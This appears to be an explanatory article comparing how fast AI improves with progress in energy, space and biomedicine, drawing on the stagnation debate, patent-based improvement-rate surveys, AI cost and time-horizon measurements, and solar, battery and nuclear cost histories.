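# Uneven technological progress: why AI advances faster than energy, space and biomedical technology, and what that means for risk

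## Where the idea of uneven progress comes from

Computer chips and the AI systems that run on them get noticeably better each year, while nuclear reactors, rockets and medicines usually take years or decades to change as much. Economists and investors have argued about this difference since about 2011. At first the debate had little to do with AI and was about why incomes in the United States had stopped rising as they once did.

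In 2022, large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, became good enough to pass for a human in conversation, and developers have replaced their best models many times since. A nuclear reactor begun that same year might not be switched on until 2037, if the work takes the fifteen years that the investor Peter Thiel mentions in The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*. That figure fits the slowest Western projects better than the average one. Spacecraft still launch on chemical rockets, though cheaper ones, and doctors still have no cure for dementia.

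### The stagnation thesis

Peter Thiel, who made his fortune in internet companies as a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, argued in 2011 that progress had slowed in most other fields of technology. His *National Review* essay, *The End of the Future*, began with travel. Sailing ships, railways, cars and aircraft had each raised the speed at which people could move, but that trend ended when airlines retired Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet, in 2003. He saw a larger failure in energy behind this slowdown. Oil cost more in 2011, after inflation, than in the crisis of 1979–80, and nuclear power had never produced the electricity "too cheap to meter" that its supporters promised in 1954.

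Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* gathers more of the evidence from Thiel's talks and articles. Grain yields rose 126 percent between 1950 and 1980 but only 47 percent over the next three decades. American men gained 4.7 years of life expectancy from 1970 to 1990 and 3.8 years from 1990 to 2010. The Space Shuttle cost more than the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, but did less and was more dangerous. Of these examples, only the Shuttle was a step backwards. Growth in grain yields slowed seriously, from nearly 3 percent a year to a little over 1 percent, but did not stop.

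Computers were the exception. *Whither Hence?* (Pollack, 2011) reproduces passages of the essay in which Thiel points to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. This pace can be expressed as an *improvement rate*, the yearly percentage by which a technology's performance, or its performance per dollar, gets better. Doubling every 24 months is an improvement rate of 41 percent, and doubling every 18 months is 59 percent. At 3 percent, doubling takes 23 years.

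Thiel describes the split as one between "bits", meaning software, the internet and the computers behind them, and "atoms", meaning physical things that have to be built, moved, grown or injected. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that in the late 1960s the word "technology" would have suggested rockets, farming and new medicines as well as computers, whereas now it means almost only information technology. His venture capital firm summed up the complaint in the slogan "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a criticism of Twitter, which originally limited messages to that length.

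Thiel used pay to judge whether technology as a whole had slowed, because a list of disappointing fields can be countered with a list of successes. He reasoned that rapid progress ought to make people richer, and that since American wages had been more or less flat since 1973, progress had probably been slow, with the gains in computers and the failure in energy roughly cancelling out. In a later talk that Wang quotes, he said that average American incomes rose 350 percent between 1932 and 1972 and 22 percent between 1972 and 2012. That comparison favours the earlier period because it starts near the bottom of the Great Depression. Flat wages are also weak evidence of slow progress, because the gains from technology may go to people other than wage earners.

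Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, ran into the same difficulty. *The Great Stagnation*, his pamphlet also from 2011, argued that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, the great inventions of 1880 to 1940, and a large supply of clever children with little schooling. It argued that most of this fruit was gone by the 1970s and that later advances would come in smaller steps. His main evidence was median family income, which he calculated would have passed $90,000 if it had kept growing at its earlier postwar rate. The reviewer in the Cato Institute's *Book Review* replied that output per person had kept growing at a fairly healthy pace after 1973, so any explanation of the stalled median income had to account for that too. Running out of free land and great inventions does not obviously do so, since it should also have slowed growth in output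 per person.

Cowen's partial answer was that the output figures are too high. Statisticians value most government services at what they cost, so a department that spends more appears to produce more. Health care and education together made up more than a fifth of the economy, and he thought extra spending on them had bought little or no improvement in results.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, tried to measure innovation more directly. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) relies on *total factor productivity*, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If a bakery with the same bakers, the same hours and the same ovens turns out 103 loaves where it used to turn out 100, its total factor productivity has gone up by 3 percent. For a whole economy the calculation is a subtraction:

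growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

What remains covers new machines and medicines, but also better management and any error in the other terms. Daily Quiddity (2016) reproduced Gordon's figures for the United States:

| Period | Yearly growth in total factor productivity |
| --- | --- |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
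| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

These small differences become large as they compound. After fifty years of growth at 1.89 percent a year, the same labour and capital produce about two and a half times as much. At 0.4 percent, they produce 22 percent more. The faster growth between 1994 and 2004 came from computers and the internet, which Gordon argues lifted growth for one decade before their effect faded.

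Gordon's numbers, unlike Thiel's, suggest that the middle of the twentieth century was the unusual period, and that the slower growth afterward was closer to a return to normal than to a breakdown. He wrote in a 2016 summary for the IMF that output per hour of work grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, more than a percentage point faster than in the thirty years before or the forty-four years after.

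*The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) predicted that US output per person would grow at 0.9 percent a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007, down from 2.0 percent between 1891 and 2007. At the slower rate, output per person takes 77 years to double instead of 35. The paper attributes the slowdown mainly to four "headwinds" that a burst of invention would not remove, including an ageing population, slower gains in schooling and government debt. Technology plays a smaller part in the forecast, though people often cite Gordon as a pessimist about it.

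J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, took the slogan about flying cars literally. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), he argued that engineers could have built them, but that a lack of energy got in the way. American energy use per person had climbed for generations and then flattened in the 1970s, and the technologies that stalled were largely the ones that needed a lot of power. Hall blamed regulation and lawsuits. The blog Bayesian Investor, which compared Hall's explanation with Cowen's, said Hall had decent evidence that regulation and lawsuits had strangled innovation in energy-intensive industries. Flat energy use doesn't by itself show that technology stalled, though, because progress can also lower energy use, as when a new refrigerator does the same job on half the electricity.

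Hall and Cowen disagree about why some fields progress slowly. Cowen argues that the easy discoveries are gone, and if so, new laws will not bring them back. Hall argues that many of those discoveries are still there, but people have made it too hard to use them.

The worst prediction in Thiel's essay was also about energy. He expected that, without dramatic breakthroughs, coal might replace oil, because wind and solar power would stay much more expensive. Solar panels have since become far cheaper without any single breakthrough. They followed an *experience curve*, in which unit cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, a panel that costs $100 when makers have produced a million of them costs $80 at two million and $64 at four million. Cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the total number made so far and b is about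 0.32 for a 20 percent fall. Because cost in this formula depends on the number made and not on time, a product gets cheaper quickly when its sales grow rapidly. Customers order reactors only a few at a time, so reactor costs can fall very slowly even if each doubling would cut them substantially.

### Where AI fits

By 2025 the exception had grown much larger, but Thiel still mostly held to the thesis. New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes at length from his conversation that June with Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. Thiel said the thesis was "never an absolute thesis" and that progress had slowed without stopping. He put AI "roughly on the scale of the internet in the late '90s", which he took to mean perhaps one extra percentage point of economic growth a year for 10 to 15 years. He was not sure this would be enough to end the stagnation.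 He also found it a little unhealthy that only AI was advancing, and said he would like to see trips to Mars and cures for dementia as well.

In December 2025 he added a reason why the two halves of the economy might come into conflict. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he says that data centres need a great deal of electricity, which belongs to the world of atoms, where regulation makes it hard to raise supply quickly. Power would then be a *bottleneck*, a slow step or scarce input that limits a whole process however fast the other steps become. For example, if a medicine takes two years to design and eight to test, software that cuts the design work to a single day shortens the whole process from ten years to about eight. Improving the software further would save almost no time, because the eight years of testing remain.

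Cowen sees a different bottleneck in the willingness of people and organisations to change how they work. The podcast summary in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once* describes adoption, rather than intelligence, as possibly the main bottleneck. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he expects AI to add half a percentage point a year to American growth, because about half the economy (government, charities, universities and health care) resists change. Over fifteen years, that would make the economy about 8 percent larger than without AI, while Thiel's estimate of a full point would make it about 16 percent larger. Both figures are modest for a technology that both men take seriously. Thiel called his estimate a placeholder, and it dates from mid-2025, which is already old for an AI forecast.

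Some signs point the other way. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that companies were entering a "harvest phase", when they start to see returns on the money and effort they spent learning to use a technology. But one good year is weak evidence, since Gordon's table includes a good decade that did not last.

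Other critics think the thesis was wrong from the start. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply to the Douthat interview, argues that small advances, and new combinations of old ones, often add up to a transformation, and that the internet and AI are not trivial exceptions. *Peter Thiel’s Pessimism Is (Largely) Mistaken* measures prices in hours of work. By that measure, an average worker can now buy 3.61 units of the goods compared for the labour that bought one in 1979. The same worker can earn enough for a smartphone in under 24 hours, whereas a device with its abilities would have cost over $100 million in 1991.

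Carson (2012), in *The Great Stagnation*, goes further and argues that growth looks slow *because* technology is moving fast. For example, when a free website replaces a printed encyclopaedia that cost a month's wages, readers are better off, but the sales that used to count as output disappear. If much of modern progress is like this, then incomes and total factor productivity, the measures Thiel and Gordon both rely on, are poor gauges of it.

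This seems right, but it applies most to digital goods, which Thiel had already set aside as the exception. No similar effect hides the progress of a reactor that takes fifteen years to build. The critics have a good case that technology as a whole never stagnated, but their best examples are digital too, so they don't refute the claim that progress is uneven.

### Three meanings of "stall"

People who argue about uneven progress often conflate largely unrelated claims. Someone who says a field has stalled may mean that its performance is improving slowly, that its products cost more than they used to, or that people are slow to deploy what already works.

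Dementia treatment has improved slowly in performance. No cure exists at any price, and Thiel himself allows that the problem may be unsolvable. The problem in American construction is rising cost rather than lost knowledge. In one of the remarks that Wang collected, Thiel complains that an access road to the Golden Gate Bridge cost more, after inflation, than the bridge did in the 1930s. The problem with nuclear power is largely deployment, because reactors have supplied electricity since the 1950s. Thiel told The Harvard Salient that there are "a decent number of pretty good ideas out there" in nuclear power and biotechnology, and that the hard part is getting them past the regulators.

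The distinction weakens his favourite example, Concorde. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so its retirement shows that airlines could not make supersonic travel profitable, not that engineers had reached a limit. A field can also advance slowly on one measure and quickly on another. Solar panels, for example, became far cheaper while the share of sunlight they convert rose slowly.

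The reason a field progresses slowly also affects how much AI could help. An AI system that is good at research might find a drug that chemists have missed. It is much less clear what it could do about a working reactor design that is waiting for a licence.

This raises three questions. The first is how large the gap between AI and the slower fields is when measured. The second is whether the gap is caused by how the technologies are put together, how long experiments take, or money and law. The third is how the gap affects risk, since Thiel regards stagnation as a danger in its own right, while others worry that powerful AI will arrive before the defences against it.

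## How fast different technologies improve

The broadest measurement of the gap is *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), which covers 1,757 fields of technology, from network software to candles. The paper estimates most of their improvement rates from patents because, at the time, researchers had reliable long-term performance records for only about 30 fields, which together held less than 15 percent of US patents.

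The survey assumes that performance in each domain grows exponentially:

Q(t) = Q0 exp(k(t − t0))

Here Q(t) is performance in year t, for instance the number of bits a memory chip stores per dollar, Q0 is performance in the starting year t0, and k is the improvement rate. Performance doubles every ln 2 / k years, or about 0.693 / k. Because k compounds continuously, it is lower than the improvement from one year to the next. Moore's law, for example, has a k of 35 percent, which corresponds to an improvement of 41 percent a year. The difference is small for slow technologies, but a k of 200 percent multiplies performance by more than seven each year.

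### From patents to rates

To define technology domains, Singh and colleagues began with 5.08 million patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and mid-2015. Examiners file each patent under both an American and an international classification system, and the researchers treated each overlap between an American class and an international class as a possible domain. For example, the American class for internal-combustion engines and the international class for piston engines share more than 20,000 patents, and this overlap became a domain. The researchers discarded overlaps smaller than chance would produce, such as the one between image projectors and electrical switchboards, which share two patents when about nine would be expected by chance. They also dropped overlaps with fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 domains contain 97 percent of the patents.

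The researchers next measured how central each domain is in the network of patent citations. Patents cite earlier patents, so a chain of citations can connect two inventions that are decades apart. A patent is central if many of these chains run through it. But older patents have had more time to collect citations, and inventors in some fields cite more than those in others. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the citations 1,000 times, keeping the number and ages of each patent's citations the same. They compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled networks, then ranked the patent against others from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1.

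The last step turns a domain's average centrality, X, into an improvement rate. Singh and colleagues took the 30 technologies with known rates and fitted a formula that predicts the rate from X:

k = exp(6.217X − 4.974) × exp(σ²/2)

The second factor, in which σ² is a variance, corrects the bias introduced by converting back from logarithms. Without it, an average centrality of 0.5 gives a k of 15 percent, and 0.7 gives 54 percent. Central domains may improve faster because they can borrow more advances from other fields.

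### What the survey found

The average technology domain improves by 19.2 percent a year, but a few very fast domains pull that average up. More than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year. Only 201 domains, about one in nine, improve faster than the 36.5 percent reported for computer chips, and the 20 fastest all involve software.

| Domain | Improvement rate (k) | Doubling time in years |
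| --- | --- | --- |
| Client-server software | 228.8% | 0.3 |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 9.8 |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 10.7 |
| Enzymatic biology | 5.6% | 12.4 |

These figures support Thiel's observation that computing is the exception, but they also suggest that the slow fields improve at ordinary rates. Pharmaceuticals improve more than twice as fast as candles, at 2.8 percent. The distinction between bits and atoms is also blurry, because chips are physical objects made in factories. So are liquid-crystal displays, whose design has an estimated improvement rate of 128.6 percent.

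Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain, which they used as a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2 percent of the variation in how fast domains improve. Pharmaceuticals have 118,270 patents and client-server software has 64,666, yet the software's estimated improvement rate is 32 times as high.

This result is weaker than it looks because the shuffling compares patents within their own classes, which by design removes any effect of class size on a single patent's centrality. The researchers regrouped the patents into new domains and argue that an effect could therefore still have appeared, but the method may have hidden part of it. Comparing fields also cannot show what would happen if one received more money.

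### Checking the estimates against observed costs

The survey's patents end in 2015, before large language models existed, so it doesn't cover them. Its rates are also predictions. In earlier work on the 30 measured technologies, centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The survey notes that hardly anyone has measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine, so its most striking estimates are the hardest to check. At the estimated 228.8 percent a year, client-server software would become more than eight billion times better in a decade, and it is hard to think of a measure by which it improved that much.

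"Performance" also means different things in different fields. Engineers can agree to measure data storage in bits per dollar, but a better drug might save more lives, have fewer side effects or need fewer doses, and no common unit covers all of these.

Estimates of improvement rates also depend on the formula used. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (Guo, Park and Magee, 2016) uses an older formula that predicts a domain's improvement rate, k, from the average publication year of its patents and the citations they receive in their first three years. Moving the average year forward by ten adds 15.5 percentage points to the predicted rate, so young fields look fast almost automatically.

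Observed costs provide an independent check. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies and calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of each. A fall of 0.10 in log cost corresponds to a k of 10 percent in performance per dollar, so the two studies can be compared, although their fields match only roughly.

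| Field | Singh and colleagues, from patents | Farmer and Lafond, from costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory chips | 41.2% | 45% |
| Plastics | 10.6–12.1% | 6% (polystyrene) to 10% (polypropylene) |
| Magnetic storage | 19.5% | 58% (hard disks) |
| Biological molecules | 5.6% (enzymatic biology) | 84% (DNA sequencing) |

The studies' estimates are close for chips, fairly close for plastics, and far apart for hard disks and DNA sequencing. Part of the difference arises because the patent domain for enzymatic biology covers far more than sequencing. An average for a broad field can hide one technology that is improving extremely quickly, so the survey is more useful for comparing large groups of technologies than for estimating the rate of any one of them.

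Thirteen of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies showed no clear improvement, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year in their data. They left these 13 out of their forecasts because they were studying technologies that improve. Singh and colleagues' formula cannot give a negative rate of improvement, because an exponential is always positive. Both studies therefore somewhat overstate how much technology improves.

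To find out how long trends last, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from earlier dates for costs that were already known. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. When a forecast is based on five past yearly changes in cost, its typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year. Long-run trends were still consistent enough to be useful. Technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically. On their fitted line, a technology improving by 5 percent a year has typical yearly shocks of about 6 percentage points, and one improving by 50 percent has shocks of about 40. If AI follows the same pattern, its future pace is harder to predict than that of plastics or solar panels.

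### Measured rates of AI progress

The AI measure closest to these cost series is the price of a fixed level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold a year, a k of 256 percent, which means it halved roughly every three months. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

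Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, calculate that this is 18 times as fast as the fall in lithium battery prices and four times as fast as the fall in DNA sequencing prices. The older data give similar ratios, about 19 for batteries using Singh and colleagues' rate and about three for sequencing using Farmer and Lafond's.

How fast prices fall depends on the test and on how recently a level of performance was first reached. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and another that found only 3.23-fold on a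 mathematics competition.

Investors may be paying for part of the price cut, since AI companies lose money, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected. But a constant subsidy lowers the price without changing how fast it falls. Even if OpenAI had sold o3 at full cost and its successor at a tenth of cost, OpenAI's cost in the science example would still have fallen about 70-fold.

Another measure follows what the best models can do, whatever the price. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system fails at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of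 success to the human time t, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*, since the chance is exactly one half when t equals h. The time horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. Nor does it mean a coin toss on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

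METR (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.6-fold a year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year, presumably for only the more recent models. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

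The trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because as of its January 2026 update METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

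A third measure is *perplexity*, which scores how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, the task it learns during pretraining. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely continuations. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

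If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by 2 percent a year before the break and by 14 percent a year after it. By this measure, AI was improving more slowly than candles during years when the price of a given test score was falling 13-fold. But no model can predict text perfectly, so perplexity has a floor, and small reductions can bring large gains in ability.

The break in the trend, which so far appears in one company's pretraining data, may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss, the measure behind perplexity, leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Techkoll's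 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of AI ability show no sharp acceleration in 2026. METR's hypothesis for the gap is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

### Why a benchmark point is not a watt

A watt is the same amount of power whichever solar panel produces it, so if the cost per watt halves, a buyer with a fixed budget gets twice the power. Test scores are a less clear measure of improvement. If an AI model's score rises from 90 to 99 percent, the score has improved by 10 percent but the error rate has fallen by 90 percent, and these figures imply very different rates of improvement. A score also cannot pass 100 percent, so progress on any test must eventually appear to stop, even if the models keep getting better.

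Time horizons avoid the ceiling, but equal increases in task length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can therefore hide changes in how much harder tasks get with each doubling.

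The price of reaching a fixed score is the AI measure closest to cost per watt, because quality stays the same and only the price changes. But it tracks the price of abilities that AI already has and doesn't measure what the newest models can do for the first time. The comparison also holds only if two models with the same score are equally useful, which is often untrue outside the test. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard test's automatic checks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test on the organization's own work, in which none of six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

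Cost per watt is a flawed measure, since a panel is only part of what solar electricity costs, but its meaning stays the same from year to year. We can safely conclude from these numbers that AI is improving much faster than batteries or medicines, but not that it is becoming useful 19 times as fast as batteries are.

### What productivity statistics show and miss

If the average technology improves by 19 percent a year, it seems odd that total factor productivity in the United States grew by only 0.4 percent a year between 2004 and 2014, on Gordon's figures. Much of the difference is a matter of weighting. Singh and colleagues' average counts candles and semiconductors equally, whereas in productivity statistics an industry counts roughly in proportion to how much people spend on it:

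growth in total factor productivity ≈ sum over industries of (share of spending × productivity growth)

An industry with 2 percent of spending that improves by 40 percent a year adds only 0.8 percentage points to overall growth. Its contribution may also shrink as it improves. If its price halves and customers buy no more than before, its share of spending roughly halves, and so does its contribution the following year. Slowly improving industries with large shares of spending, such as health care, therefore have a large effect on overall growth. Better technology also doesn't always produce more output. For example, a delivery van whose battery stores twice as much energy doesn't make twice as many deliveries.

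The statistics also miss improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with televisions, which became far better over the years in ways that a simple price series leaves out. Statisticians try to correct for such changes, but they have to judge how much a better picture is worth, and that kind of judgment is harder for AI. If a chatbot subscription costs the same each month while the model behind it improves several times a year, an uncorrected price index shows no change.

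Slow adoption can lower productivity figures for a while, because a company adopting AI pays for the staff and computers before it produces any extra output.

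## Progress in energy technology

Some energy technologies have improved about as fast as anything outside computing, while others have not improved or have become more expensive. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compares costs over 140 years. After adjusting for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much at the end of that period as at the beginning. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become roughly 10 percent cheaper each year for several decades, while nuclear power has become more expensive.

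Fuel prices stayed flat even though the technology for finding and extracting fuel improved greatly. Producers use up the easiest deposits first, so much of each improvement goes into reaching poorer or deeper ones. An industry can therefore make a lot of technical progress without its prices falling.

In 2011 Thiel expected solar power to stay expensive, and energy modellers also underestimated how fast its cost would fall. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have cut the cost by about a quarter, while the actual rate cut it by about four-fifths. Many of the models also assumed a floor below which costs could never go,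 and solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power has become more than a thousand times cheaper since its first commercial use in 1958. For recent years the usual measure is the *levelised cost of electricity*, which spreads the whole cost of a plant over everything it generates:

levelised cost = present value of all building, financing and running costs / present value of all electricity produced

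By this measure, power from new large solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89 percent less than in 2010, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the yearly survey of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The survey also estimates that each doubling of the world's solar capacity has cut the cost of a complete installed system by about 34 percent, a relationship known as an experience curve. For the panels alone, and for lithium-ion battery cells, the usual long-run estimates are closer to 20 percent.

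These percentages are less like laws of nature than they look. IRENA's regional estimates run from 15 percent in Brazil to 49 percent in Europe, but European installers are unlikely to learn three times as fast as Brazilian ones. Europe imports most of its panels, so it benefited from progress in factories elsewhere while its own capacity doubled fewer times, which makes its learning curve look steep. Way and colleagues also point out that experience does not directly cause costs to fall, but accompanies research, investment and effort and is easier to measure.

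It is also hard to tell whether costs fall with production or simply with time. Solar output grew by 44 percent a year for three decades, doubling about every two years, and with growth that steady both explanations predict the same fall in cost. Their predictions differ when growth slows. The world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, after adding a record 511 gigawatts that year. At that pace the next doubling will take nearly five years, so an experience curve predicts that costs will fall more slowly even if nothing goes wrong with the technology. Dardour and colleagues expect installed costs to fall by about 40 percent by 2035, after falling 88 percent between 2010 and 2025.

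Some of the recent fall wasn't technical progress either. Panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built so many factories that they were selling at close to the cost of production. With margins that thin, prices can't fall much further unless production costs do.

Batteries have a similar history. According to McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, lithium-ion packs cost an average of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025. That is an improvement rate of about 17 percent a year, somewhat above the 13.3 percent that Singh and colleagues estimated for batteries and fuel cells from patents. Excess factory capacity helped here too. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) lists it, along with intense competition, among the reasons that pack prices fell in 2025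 even though battery metals became more expensive.

Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that battery pack prices rose to $117 per kWh in 2026 from $111 in 2025, a figure BloombergNEF had restated. This was only the second yearly increase since BloombergNEF's price series began. Packs for electric cars rose by 2 percent, but those for stationary storage, which grids and data centres use, rose by 23 percent. Demand for storage exceeded supply, and tariffs raised the North American average to $145, compared with $88 in China. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* reports that BloombergNEF's head of battery supply chain research still expects prices to fall over the coming years, though more gradually than before.

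One bad year is not strong evidence against her. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to 53 improving technologies, and it implies typical yearly shocks of around 15 percentage points for a technology that improves by 17 percent a year. The 2026 price was about 22 points off the trend, which is a large deviation but not an extraordinary one. Battery packs still cost about 92 percent less than in 2010.

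### Why American reactors became more expensive

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the construction costs of 107 American nuclear plants. They used *overnight costs*, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in a single night. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a plant rose by about 115 percent, for example from $1 billion to $2.15 billion.

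An average over all reactors could hide savings on particular designs if utilities kept moving to bigger, more complicated ones. The researchers looked separately at the four standard designs of which American utilities had built more than 8 gigawatts. Under an industry guideline, costs should fall by 6 percent with each doubling beyond that point. Costs rose for all four designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same nominal design differed in detail, so this isn't quite a test of building the same plant repeatedly.

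Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why one common design, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, cost more to build in 1987 than in 1976, even though the design had stayed the same. They used a government database that divides the reactor's cost into 61 accounts, and calculated each account's share of the total increase. *Indirect costs* made up 72 percent of it. These are the costs of supporting construction rather than of the plant's own materials, equipment and labour: engineering, supervision, scheduling, temporary buildings and payroll taxes.

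The researchers then built a more detailed model of one part, the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. In simplified form, the model gives the cost of each structure per watt of the plant's output as

cost = (volume / output) × (material fraction × material price + wage / installation rate)

where the installation rate is the volume of steel or concrete that workers put in place per hour. If a worker who earns $50 an hour installs half a cubic metre in that time, labour costs $100 per cubic metre. If the rate halves, labour costs $200, though neither the wage nor the design has changed.

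Slower installation of materials largely explains what went wrong in American nuclear construction between 1976 and 1987. Installation rates fell by 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete. Productivity also declined across American construction as a whole, but five to six times more slowly. In interviews, workers at nuclear sites described losing 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in one another's way. At the two most recent American projects, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, workers installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in the industry's cost guidelines.

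After 1987, design became the larger cause of rising costs. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor can cool itself in an emergency without pumps or operators, by letting air flow between the steel shell and the concrete around it. Because the two layers no longer support each other, both had to be stronger, and the steel became five times as thick. That change accounts for 70 percent of the increase in the building's cost between 1987 and 2017.

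Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. Another 30 percent comes from research and development, including the new design, and the remaining 40 percent or so from worsening performance on site that no rule required. The 30 percent for safety is better read as a minimum, because the AP1000's cooling system was itself partly a safety measure and the researchers counted some slower work under new quality standards as research and development. The containment's direct cost was also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs were much larger, and the database's 1988 commentary lists the spread of safety regulations and codes first among their causes, followed by owners' reactions to those rules and by rework as requirements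 changed. This evidence gives some support to those who blame regulation, as Hall does, but not to the idea that regulation explains nearly everything.

Delays raise the cost of nuclear plants further because builders pay interest until the plant opens. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later. Vogtle's owners first expected its two new reactors to cost $14 billion, but the reactors cost about $35 billion and entered service in 2023 and 2024.

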